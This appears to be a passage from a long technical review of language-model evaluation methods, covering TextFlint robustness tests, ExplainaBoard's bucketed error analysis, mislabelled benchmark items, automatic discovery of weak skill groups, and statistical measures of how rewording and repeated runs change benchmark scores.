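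Two other models show the same pattern. MemNet's scores match BERT-base's almost exactly. After retraining, MGAN got 76.26% on RevTgt, 14.09% on RevNon and 16.76% on AddDiff. Its macro-F1 scores fit the formula each time, so it presumably answered "negative" throughout. Its accuracy on RevTgt had been 14.99% before retraining, so the largest gain in the table, 61 points, came from a model that had apparently stopped distinguishing between reviews.

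The table's averages also contain errors. In the table, average accuracy on RevNon rises from 68.23% to 72.96%, but the ten retrained models average 66.18%, so accuracy fell. Average macro-F1 on RevTgt rises from 14.96 to 28.13, but the first figure should be 23.20, which cuts the gain from 13 points to 5. LCF-BERT, another version of BERT, has nearly the same results on AddDiff as on RevTgt, so somebody may have pasted results into the wrong columns.

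Retraining did help some models. BERT+aspect improved in both accuracy and macro-F1 on all three changes. On AddDiff, its accuracy rose from 78.39% to 92.21% and its macro-F1 from 63.63 to 74.66. The plain LSTM's accuracy on AddDiff rose from 48.76% to 78.98%, and its macro-F1 nearly doubled. These gains may not carry over to other reviews, because the same program altered the training and test texts, so a model could learn, for example, to ignore remarks at the end of a review. The table also has no scores on the original reviews after retraining, which a developer would need before using the method.

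The share of positive labels also affects how the main results look. A program that answered "positive" without reading anything would get 78.5% on RevNon and 76.3% on AddDiff, beating nine of the ten original models on RevNon and six on AddDiff. It would fail badly on RevTgt, so it isn't a better model, but an average accuracy of 67.7% on RevNon is worse than it first appears. Reporting the score for always giving the same answer on each altered test set would have made both this and the failed retraining obvious.

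### What changed in the published version

The peer-reviewed version appeared in August 2021 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Gui and colleagues removed the claim about BERT's 50% decline from the abstract but kept it in the introduction. They had written in the preprint that the results made most experimental models "almost unusable in real scenarios", but in the published paper they say only that most models need to be more robust.

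The published paper omits the preprint's tables on combinations, retraining and commercial services. Its only remaining table of model results covers restaurant reviews, and it refers readers to the project's website for the rest. Readers can therefore use the paper to confirm the sentiment part of the claim about BERT, but not the other two parts. Space may explain the cuts, since the paper describes a tool and runs to nine pages with references. The published version doesn't correct the preprint's errors, so anyone who cites the combination or retraining results is relying on uncorrected tables.

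The main sentiment results hold up. The ten rows for RevTgt average to the printed 31.16%, and independent native speakers had checked similar items in earlier work by Xing and colleagues.

### The same tests on GPT-3.5

Two years later, Chen and colleagues, including several of TextFlint's creators, used 66 of its changes to test text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI that works from prompts. They used 21 datasets covering nine tasks, with about 116,000 test items. Each prompt contained zero, one or three solved examples. For each dataset, the researchers collected many prompts and reported the average score of the three that performed best, so users who write their own prompts may get lower scores.

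The table compares text-davinci-003, given three examples, with BERT-base fine-tuned for each task. The CoNLL 2003 results are for the cased version of BERT. The MultiNLI results are for the same part of the benchmark as the 2021 results.

| Dataset and change | Score | BERT-base | Fall (points) | GPT-3.5 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, RevTgt | accuracy | 90.44 → 38.72 | 51.7 | 92.52 → 70.68 | 21.8 |
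| SQuAD1.1, AddSentDiverse | exact match | 79.25 → 27.93 | 51.3 | 77.85 → 57.53 | 20.3 |
| MultiNLI, SwapAnt (antonyms) | accuracy | 85.10 → 55.69 | 29.4 | 96.34 → 89.61 | 6.7 |
| MultiNLI, NumWord | accuracy | 82.97 → 46.06 | 36.9 | 74.99 → 41.59 | 33.4 |
| MultiNLI, AddSent (irrelevant text) | accuracy | 84.43 → 55.25 | 29.2 | 73.66 → 37.92 | 35.7 |
| CoNLL 2003, CrossCategory | F1 | 91.42 → 44.42 | 47.0 | 57.62 → 30.93 | 26.7 |

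GPT-3.5 and BERT started from similar scores on the tests with reversed opinions and distracting sentences, but GPT-3.5 did much better once the text was changed. These are the most convincing signs of progress in the study. On named entities, GPT-3.5 also lost fewer points than BERT, but it started so low that it still lost 46% of its score. Results on inference were mixed, and irrelevant text hurt GPT-3.5 more than it hurt BERT.

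In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report GPT-3.5's largest fall on inference as 35.74%. This is the AddSent fall in the table, measured in percentage points, and it amounts to 49% of the starting score. Their results include a larger fall on SNLI with three examples, where replacing words with antonyms lowered accuracy by 49 points, from 94.65% to 45.41%.

Chen and colleagues also list "number sensitivity" as a special weakness of GPT-3.5 compared with fine-tuned models, but their inference results don't support this. On the other part of MultiNLI, GPT-3.5 lost between 17 and 31 points when numbers were changed, depending on the number of examples, while four fine-tuned models lost between 34 and 43. In their discussion of those results, they call the robustness comparable.

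One of GPT-3.5's apparent wins is doubtful. The MRPC benchmark tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. On 402 pairs with changed numbers, fine-tuned BERT fell from 91.14% to 0.00%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 67.99% to 97.51%. A score of zero suggests that every altered pair had the same gold label, "different", and that BERT kept answering "same". BERT clearly missed the changed numbers, but a model that leans towards "different" will do well on such a set whether or not it detects them. The older text-davinci-001 got 98.4% on the altered pairs but only 53.8% on ordinary MRPC pairs, little better than chance.

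Tests of named entity recognition have a similar problem. On the ACE 2005 dataset, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 54 to 71 on items with unfamiliar names inserted and to 77 on items with acronyms written out. BERT's F1 fell on both. The altered items were evidently easier for GPT-3.5, so changes in score on them don't measure robustness alone.

The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the change to the text. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 89.5% to 55.3% under AddDiff, and results varied widely across the three prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With three examples, accuracy on the altered reviews rose to 89.5% and the standard deviation shrank to 7.5 points, so much of the original fall came from the prompt. More examples didn't help on film reviews, where GPT-3.5 often answered "neutral" although the prompt allowed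 only positive and negative. It did so more often as the number of examples grew, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from about 92% with one example to 86% with three.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion study by much of the same team, examined whether newer models were more robust. It compared six OpenAI models on the same 21 datasets. Two models answered 100 items per dataset, two answered up to 1,000, and text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo answered every item. Small differences between models are unreliable when based on only 100 items.

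The two studies also disagree about some of their shared results. For text-davinci-002 on restaurant reviews with AddDiff, Chen and colleagues report a fall from 92.48% to 86.46% with one example in the prompt and from 90.36% to 74.14% with three. Ye and colleagues report the first pair of numbers for three examples. At least one study has the wrong label, so it is unclear whether the model lost 6 points or 16 with three examples.

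The scoring rule created another false contrast. With no examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 27.9 on exact match on SQuAD1.1. Ye and colleagues explain that it tended to reply in full sentences, which often contained the right answer but didn't exactly match the reference answer. Once the prompt included three examples, it gave short answers and scored 63.6.

Ye and colleagues conclude that more capable models weren't always more robust. The results on SQuAD1.1 with three examples fit this, although the models' original scores differ. Adding a distracting sentence lowered F1 by 19.6 points for text-davinci-001, the oldest of the five models in that comparison, by 21.6 points for text-davinci-003, and by 22.7 points for gpt-3.5-turbo.

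## How ExplainaBoard breaks a score into groups

ExplainaBoard, which Liu and colleagues released as a website and a free program, uses the answers a system has already given to an existing test to look for weaknesses, whereas TextFlint makes new test items.

### From outputs to buckets

The user starts with a file containing the system's output and the gold label for every test item. ExplainaBoard then describes each item by its attributes, which are properties a program can measure. It has nine attributes for named entity recognition, including the length of the name, the length of the sentence and the label. In "Bolton lost at home to Leeds", the name "Bolton" is one word long, appears in a six-word sentence and has the label organisation.

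The program takes one attribute at a time, sorts all the names into groups called buckets, and calculates F1 for each bucket. *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, gives two ways to set the boundaries between buckets. One divides the range of values evenly, which can leave very few names in the bucket for long names. The other puts an equal number of names in each bucket, which can group names of quite different lengths together.

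Suppose a test has 1,000 names, 40 of which have four or more words. If a system labels 94% of the shorter names correctly but only 70% of the longer ones, its overall accuracy is 93%, only a point lower than on the shorter names.

Finally, ExplainaBoard calculates a 95% confidence interval for each bucket's score by bootstrapping. For the bucket of 40 long names, it draws 40 names at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for accuracy, F1 and most other scores.

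ExplainaBoard doesn't alter any text, so it avoids TextFlint's problem of altered items with invalid labels. But it can only reveal weaknesses that the test set covers. If no test sentence contains a spelling error, no bucket will show how the system handles spelling errors. TextFlint's subpopulations have the same limit.

### The seven functions

| Function | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Single-system analysis | one system's score in each bucket |
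| Pairwise analysis | the gap between two systems in each bucket |
| Data bias analysis | the average value of an attribute in several datasets |
| Fine-grained error analysis | the items that one system, or several, got wrong |
| System combination | the score of several systems voting together |
| Confidence analysis | an interval around each score |
| Calibration analysis | a comparison of the system's confidence with its accuracy |

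"Data bias" here means any difference in the make-up of datasets. For example, a system may score lower on one dataset than on another because the names in the first are longer on average. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. ExplainaBoard checks calibration only for classification tasks, because calibration is harder to define for outputs with many parts.

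Pairwise analysis is most useful when overall scores are close. *SpanNER* (Fu, Huang and Liu, 2021) compared two designs for finding names in CoNLL 2003, the news benchmark from the TextFlint tests. Five systems labelled the text word by word, while a sixth considered every possible stretch of words. Their overall F1 scores were all between 91.57 and 92.46. With each attribute split into four buckets, the word-by-word systems mostly did better on long names and on names labelled inconsistently in the training data. The sixth system did better in sentences with many unfamiliar words.

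### LUKE, FLERT and FLAIR

Liu and colleagues demonstrate ExplainaBoard on the three best systems they had for CoNLL 2003: LUKE, FLERT and FLAIR. Single-system analysis showed that even LUKE, the best of the three, did worse on longer names. Pairwise analysis showed that LUKE beat FLERT overall but did worse on people's names. A user who mainly wants to find people in news reports might therefore prefer FLERT, although Liu and colleagues don't discuss whether the gap could be due to chance.

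ExplainaBoard then lists the names that all three systems got wrong. Some were hard cases, but others had wrong gold labels, so when three good systems all get a name wrong, it's worth checking the label first.

Later work confirmed that wrong labels were a serious problem in this benchmark. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) judged that FLERT was right and the label wrong in 47 of the 100 supposed errors they examined. For example, the benchmark labels the company William Hill as a person. They corrected 7% of the labels in the whole dataset and 9.4% in the test part. After they retrained FLERT on the corrected data, its F1 rose from 93.94 to 96.98, and only 6% of a new sample of errors came from wrong labels. Rücker and Akbik both corrected the labels and judged the errors.

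Wrong labels affect some buckets more than others. Many of the corrections concerned sports teams named after places. Across the dataset, the number of locations fell from 10,645 to 9,399, while the number of organisations rose from 9,323 to 10,492. Before the corrections, a system that correctly treated "England" as a football team would have lost points in both the location and organisation buckets.

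Finally, Liu and colleagues combined the three systems and reached an F1 of 94.65, which they report as a new record. They describe the method as a simple vote, but elsewhere they name SpanNER as the combiner for this task. SpanNER weights each system's vote by a score for how well the proposed label fits the text, then adds up the scores of the systems that agree. If two systems call "New York" a place and that label scores 0.5, its total is 1.0.

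Combining the systems by vote added only about 0.35 points to the 94.3 that *LUKE* (2020) reports for LUKE alone. *NoiseBench* (2024), which uses the corrected labels, counts 5,725 names in the test set, so 0.35 points is roughly 20 names. The more often the vote and LUKE disagreed, the more easily a gain of this size could be luck. It would be just large enough to be statistically significant if the vote fixed 60 of LUKE's errors and added 40 new ones, but not if it fixed 160 and added 140. Liu and colleagues don't give these counts. They had also picked the three systems for their high scores on this same test set, which slightly favours the combination. Correcting the labels changed FLERT's score by almost nine times as much as the vote changed LUKE's.

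### What a small bucket can show

In the example with 1,000 names, the system got 28 of the 40 long names right. The usual formula gives nearly the same interval as bootstrapping:

70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 70% ± 14 points

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 56% to 84%, still well below the 94% on shorter names. But 40 items are too few to choose between two similar systems. Suppose a second system gets 32 of the long names right, or 80%. Even if these include every name the first system got right, plus four more, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

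Checking many buckets also produces false alarms. With nine attributes and four buckets for each, a user who compares two systems that are equally good in every bucket makes 36 comparisons, each with a 5% risk:

expected false alarms = 36 × 0.05 = 1.8

The buckets overlap, since every name belongs to one bucket for each attribute. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together, so one can seem to confirm another. Bootstrap intervals don't prevent these false alarms, because the program calculates each interval as if the user were looking at that bucket alone. The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that each bucket is tested at 0.14%.

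Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how badly an uncorrected search can mislead. They took Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and set some of the questions aside. They sorted the rest by 34 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the question came from a certain field. For 20 of the properties, the error rates of questions with and without the property differed by at least 10 percentage points. None of these 20 differences was significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Only one had been significant before the correction, and its gap of 36 points shrank to 5 on the questions set aside.

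Their own procedure first compares each gap with the gaps that appear when the yes-or-no labels are shuffled. Any pattern that passes must then reappear on the questions set aside. In an artificial test of 160 questions, the model made errors on 65% of questions that needed three successive table lookups but only 7.5% of those that needed one. The procedure confirmed six patterns. Five of them involved the questions that needed three lookups, so those five probably describe the same weakness.

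A procedure this cautious misses smaller weaknesses. In simulations with samples of this size, it had an 80% chance of confirming a real difference only when the error rates differed by 36 to 47 points. It had no advantage over the standard correction, which confirmed the same six patterns and produced fewer false alarms. A user of ExplainaBoard could therefore apply the standard correction, then check any surviving patterns on fresh items.

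Testers can also use results from larger buckets to estimate a model's score on a small one. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine a model's plain average on a topic with a prediction based on its results on other topics. Their estimates were consistently more precise than plain averages and had narrower intervals. This helps estimate how weak a model is on a group, but the tester still has to define the group first.

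### What users have to supply

ExplainaBoard can reveal a weakness only if someone has defined an attribute for it. It has only two attributes for ordinary sentiment classification, so a weakness on sarcasm, for example, would probably stay hidden until a user added an attribute for it. For some attributes, people also have to label the test set. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, added new annotations to the CoNLL 2003 test documents to analyse the best systems' errors in more detail.

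Other attributes can only be calculated with the training data. Label consistency, for instance, measures how often a name has the same label in the training data as in the test set. This was easy to calculate in 2021 for a system fine-tuned on a public dataset, but it's usually impossible for a commercial language model because the training data is private.

Buckets also don't show why a system fails. If most long names in a test are organisations, a low score on long names may come from a weakness on organisations. To separate the effects of length and label, the user would have to compare long and short names with the same label, which makes the buckets even smaller.

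The method needs outputs for every item, and in 2021 few researchers published them. ExplainaBoard covered about 400 models at its release, and Liu and colleagues had to run 265 of them themselves. But the method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so a company can analyse a commercial model using only the model's answers to the company's own test questions.

ExplainaBoard no longer seems to be maintained. A March 2025 record of its code repository dates the last change to March 10, 2023, and lists 62 open issues. The newest open issue on GitHub is from December 2022 and concerns an error when loading the program. The method is simple enough to carry out in a spreadsheet. Graham Neubig, ExplainaBoard's senior author, has since co-written *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a method for finding performance differences automatically. *COMPREHEND* (2026) cites *BehaviorBox*.

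### Finding weak groups automatically

General language models handle so many kinds of question that no fixed list of attributes could cover them. Several newer methods therefore use one language model to sort the questions into groups, then measure how another model performs on each group.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of abilities from a benchmark. A language model describes the ability that each question requires. The program then groups similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until each branch ends in a single question. A language model then names every group. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

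To find weaknesses, EvalTree works down from the top and tests whether each group's accuracy is significantly below a level the user chooses. It reports a group only if its larger subgroups are weak too. For example, if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, "algebra" would be too broad a description of the problem.

Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of these tests, but they did check the weak groups on new questions. When they sorted these questions into the tree, accuracy in the weak groups generally stayed below the chosen level. This also held when they built the tree from MATH and took the new questions from another benchmark, CollegeMath. Training data aimed at the weak groups raised a small Llama model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general. These results make it unlikely that most of the weak groups were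 false alarms.

EvalTree also exposed a fault in a benchmark, as the shared errors did on CoNLL 2003. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

*CRAFT* (2026) argues that EvalTree can't show which part of an answer went wrong because it groups whole questions. A legal answer, for example, might cite the right statute but miss an exception to it. CRAFT instead groups the separate criteria a grader uses to judge each answer, so it only works on benchmarks that have such criteria.

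*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by the skills needed to solve them. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and named the skill used in each step. People checked 640 of these labels and judged 95.7% relevant. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4 points of one another overall, but Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law.

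Those two gaps are among the largest from hundreds of skills, so they are probably exaggerated, like the 36-point gap that shrank to 5. A test on held-out questions is better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills, leaving that question out when they calculated the skill scores. Accuracy was up to 3.2 points higher than with a single model throughout. The groups therefore carry over to new questions, but the gain was much smaller than the largest gaps suggest.

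*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method for rating how much a question demands of a model. It uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for abilities such as logical reasoning and for areas of knowledge. A puzzle about where someone wrongly believes a marble to be might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

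Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly, using the ratings and a measure of how easily the question can be guessed. They judged the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. Random predictions score 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy as the prediction, because that gives every question the same chance of success.

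| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model fine-tuned on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model predicted failures as well as the ratings did. The ratings did better on new tasks, and their advantage was larger on new benchmarks, where users most need a prediction. *SkillEval* (2026), which estimates a model's abilities from automatically identified skills, reports a similar figure of 0.82 for predicting single answers.

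Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in Nature, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint gives AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, so the summary may be describing AUROC as accuracy. On new benchmarks, the values were 0.83 and 0.82. The drop was larger for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

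## How robustness is turned into numbers

A robustness test produces several answers to each item, one for each wording, and testers can summarise those answers in several ways. Depending on the measure, the 25 answers in the table below give a score of 20% or 80%.

### Six measures from one table

A tester asks a model five multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in four rewordings (R1 to R4) that don't change the correct answer. The last column, p, is the share of a question's five wordings that the model answers correctly.

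| Item | Gold label | Original | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | B | 1.0 |
| 2 | D | D | D | A | D | D | 0.8 |
| 3 | A | A | C | A | C | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | C | A | C | C | A | C | 0.6 |
| 5 | B | D | D | D | D | D | 0.0 |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | |

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | original accuracy − mean accuracy on the rewordings | 60 − 55 = 5 points | How much accuracy does rewording cost? |
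| Relative drop | drop / original accuracy | 5 / 60 = 8% | How large is that cost compared with the starting score? |
| Mean over wordings | mean of p | 56% | How often is the model right on a random item in a random wording? |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of items with p = 1 | 20% | On how many items is the model right under every wording? |
| Best-case accuracy | share of items with p > 0 | 80% | On how many items is it right under at least one? |
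| Consistency | share of items with the same answer throughout | 40% | On how many items does the wording make no difference to the answer? |

The original accuracy and the mean over wordings are only 4 points apart, yet the wording decided whether the model was right on three of the five items. Some rewordings turned item 4 from wrong to right, which partly made up for the losses on items 2 and 3. If the original counts as one of the wordings, as it does here, the gains and losses fix both extremes:

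worst case = original accuracy − items lost under some rewording = 60% − 40% = 20%

best case = original accuracy + items gained under some rewording = 60% + 20% = 80%

The drop depends on which rewordings the tester includes. It is 20 points, or 33%, on R3 alone and zero on each of the other three.

"Worst case" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses the accuracy under the single change that lowers the overall score most, which here would be 40%. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) looks for a harmful wording of each item separately, which gives 20%. The second figure can never be higher than the first. From here on, "worst case" means the second.

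The mean is useful to someone who asks one question in their own words. The worst case matters more to a bank whose customers ask about the same fee in different words and must all get the right answer. The best case is useful where a program can check each answer, for example by running tests on code, and try again.

A consistent model is not necessarily accurate. The model is fully consistent on item 5, where it gives the same wrong answer every time, and a model that answered "A" to everything would have a consistency of 100%. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B answered fewer than 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Yet its result (correct, wrong or no answer) was the same under every wording for about 93% of them, mainly because it nearly always declined to answer. GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the questions correctly in the original wording but was consistent on only about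 61%.

The figure also depends on what counts as the same answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model gave different numbers for two random wordings of a GSM8K math problem 42% of the time. Counting only the cases where one answer was right and the other wrong lowers the rate to 23%.

### More wordings, lower worst case

As a tester adds wordings, worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same, and best-case accuracy can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a model always answers half of the items correctly. It answers the other half correctly with probability 0.8 on each wording, independently of the other wordings. Its mean accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. With k wordings,

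worst-case accuracy = mean of pᵏ = 0.5 × 1ᵏ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ

best-case accuracy = mean of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ)

| Wordings | Mean | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 66% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 24 | 90% | 50% | nearly 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so worst cases of 66% in one study and 50% in another may differ only because the studies used different numbers of wordings. As the number of wordings grows, the worst case approaches the share of items that the model never gets wrong, so even very rare errors lower it a lot. A model that is right 99% of the time on every item would have a worst case of 95% with 5 wordings and 79% with 24.

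Best-case accuracy has the opposite problem, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in five tries on 76% of items, and at least once in 24 tries on 99.9%. Faghih and colleagues treat a single correct answer as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write the answer itself. That is reasonable for a question about a name or a date, but not for multiple choice.

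Testing only one or two rewordings misses most of the problems whose result changes with the wording. In *The Wording Effect*, a single rewording exposed 30% of the problems on which the full set changed the result, five exposed 74%, and ten exposed 93%.

To compare studies fairly, researchers need worst-case figures for the same k. A tester who has tried m wordings can work out the figure for any smaller number. If the model was right under c of the m wordings, then

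chance that k of them are all right = (ways to choose k from c) / (ways to choose k from m)

If a model answers 8 of an item's 10 wordings correctly and k = 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets of five wordings contain only correct answers, so the item contributes 22%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up to their earlier study, uses this method to compare more than twenty models at k = 5.

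Among 118 pairs of models whose means over wordings differed by at most 2 points, 53% had one model with the better worst case and the other with the better best case. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical means, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points higher in the worst case and 9.3 points lower in the best case. Some of these reversals follow from arithmetic. With two wordings, the worst and best cases add up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, the one with the better worst case must have the worse best case. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the number of reversals. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had one model ahead by more than 2 points in the worst case and the other ahead by more than 2 points in the best case.

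### A misleading comparison with chance

A tester who finds a worst case of 50% with 24 wordings may want to know what chance alone would produce. A tempting baseline gives every item the average success rate:

0.9²⁴ = 8%

The model in the example beats the chance baseline by a wide margin only because half of the items are easier than the other half. Success on an item under one wording does not make success under the next more likely, since each item's results are independent of one another.

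If p is a model's success rate on an item and k is the number of wordings, the baseline is (mean p)ᵏ. For two or more wordings, the mean of pᵏ is larger than this baseline unless every item has the same p. Nearly every benchmark contains both easy and hard items, so nearly every model will score above the baseline. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 89.7% over about nine wordings of each GSM8K problem, which gives a baseline of roughly 40%, while its worst-case score was 70%. That difference could come entirely from some problems being easier than others. A fair baseline has to keep each item's own success rate.

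### Separating items from wordings

Both difficult items and awkward wordings make a model right on some answers and wrong on others. Romanou and colleagues measure how much of this variation comes from wording. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so if μ is the mean over all items and wordings, the variance of the scores is μ(1 − μ). For a single item, the variance across wordings is p(1 − p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest when p is 0.5. The total then splits into two parts:

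wording part = mean of p(1 − p) = μ − mean of p²

item part = variance of p = mean of p² − μ²

wording part + item part = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The brittleness share is the wording part divided by the total. In the small table, the wording part is 0.128 and the item part 0.118, so the share is 52%. For the model with a mean of 90%, the calculation is:

wording part = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08

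item part = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01

brittleness share = 0.08 / 0.09 = 89%

Now suppose the model still gets every easy item right, but its success rate on the harder half is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The wording part stays at 0.08, because 0.2 × 0.8 is the same as 0.8 × 0.2. The item part grows to 0.16, so the wording part's share of the total falls to 33%, and a much weaker model looks much less brittle by this measure.

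| Success rate on the harder half | Mean accuracy | Wording part | Item part | Brittleness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.080 | 0.160 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.080 | 0.010 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 0.024 | 0.001 | 97% |

The share therefore tends to rise as models get better at a benchmark. Between the last two rows, the failure rate on the harder items falls from 20% to 5%. The wording part shrinks to less than a third of its former size, but the item part shrinks to a sixteenth because it depends on the square of the gap between easy and hard items. The model in the last row has the highest share and the fewest failures. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high share on MMLU to this effect. The share doesn't rise, though, if the remaining errors are all on items with wrong gold labels. The model "fails" those items under every wording, so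 the wording part and the share are both zero.

Publishing the wording part next to the share would prevent most misreadings. A small sample of wordings also makes an item look steadier than it is, because with m wordings the formula gives on average only (m − 1)/m of the true wording part. In the 90% example, five wordings would give about 0.064 instead of 0.08, and a share of 71% instead of 89%. Multiplying the wording part by m/(m − 1) corrects the underestimate.

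### Repeating the same wording

A success rate of 0.8 on an item can come about in two ways. The model may always succeed under four wordings out of five and always fail under the fifth. Or it may succeed 80% of the time under any wording, because language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. If the tester collects only one answer per wording, the two cases look the same, and the split above counts both as an effect of wording. Separating them requires a third part:

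total = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between runs of a wording

The item's contribution of 0.16 goes entirely to the wording part in the first case and entirely to the run part in the second. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they call their wording part an upper bound.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also separates the variance due to items, wordings and repeated runs. It requires every wording to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, because the effects of changing these would otherwise be counted as effects of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in its results to differences between runs, and warns that researchers who take one sample per prompt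 may mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026), in *Beyond the Singular*, measured what repeated runs do to ordinary benchmark scores. They gave four open models the questions from four benchmarks and collected 50 answers to each question. If a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each one k times, the variance of the score is

(mean of p(1 − p)) / (n × k) + (variance of p) / n

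The split is the same as before, except that p is now the success rate over repeated runs of one wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two components prediction variance and data variance. Averaging more answers per question reduces the prediction variance but not the data variance. With 1,000 questions, a prediction variance of 0.08 per answer and a data variance of 0.01, the margin of error is about 1.9 points with one answer per question and 0.7 points with 50.

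Qwen 2.5 7B's best and worst single runs differed by 2.3 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and by 8.3 points on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756. If a reworded copy of MuSR lowered the model's score by 3 points in one run, the tester couldn't tell whether the rewording caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues also report a gap of 18.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, but their formula implies a gap of about 3. Something other than random variation in the answers, such as a failed run, probably affected the reported gap.

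Testers can switch off the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. This makes the answer more repeatable but not necessarily typical. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR this way, compared with an average of 29.0% over its 50 random answers.

Repeated runs also help with items like item 5 in the small table, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues picked out 18 GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong, usually giving the same answer. They read these questions and found that 44% had a wrong gold label or more than one valid interpretation.

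### Same Question, Different Answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih and colleagues report the mean, worst case and best case over rewordings for 13 models. They used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions by changing the sentence structure or the tone, for example to formal, casual or polite. The researchers threw out versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini also judged that the two versions asked the same thing and a natural language inference model found that each implied the other. The tested models then answered every wording once, with randomness switched off.

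| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Mean | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
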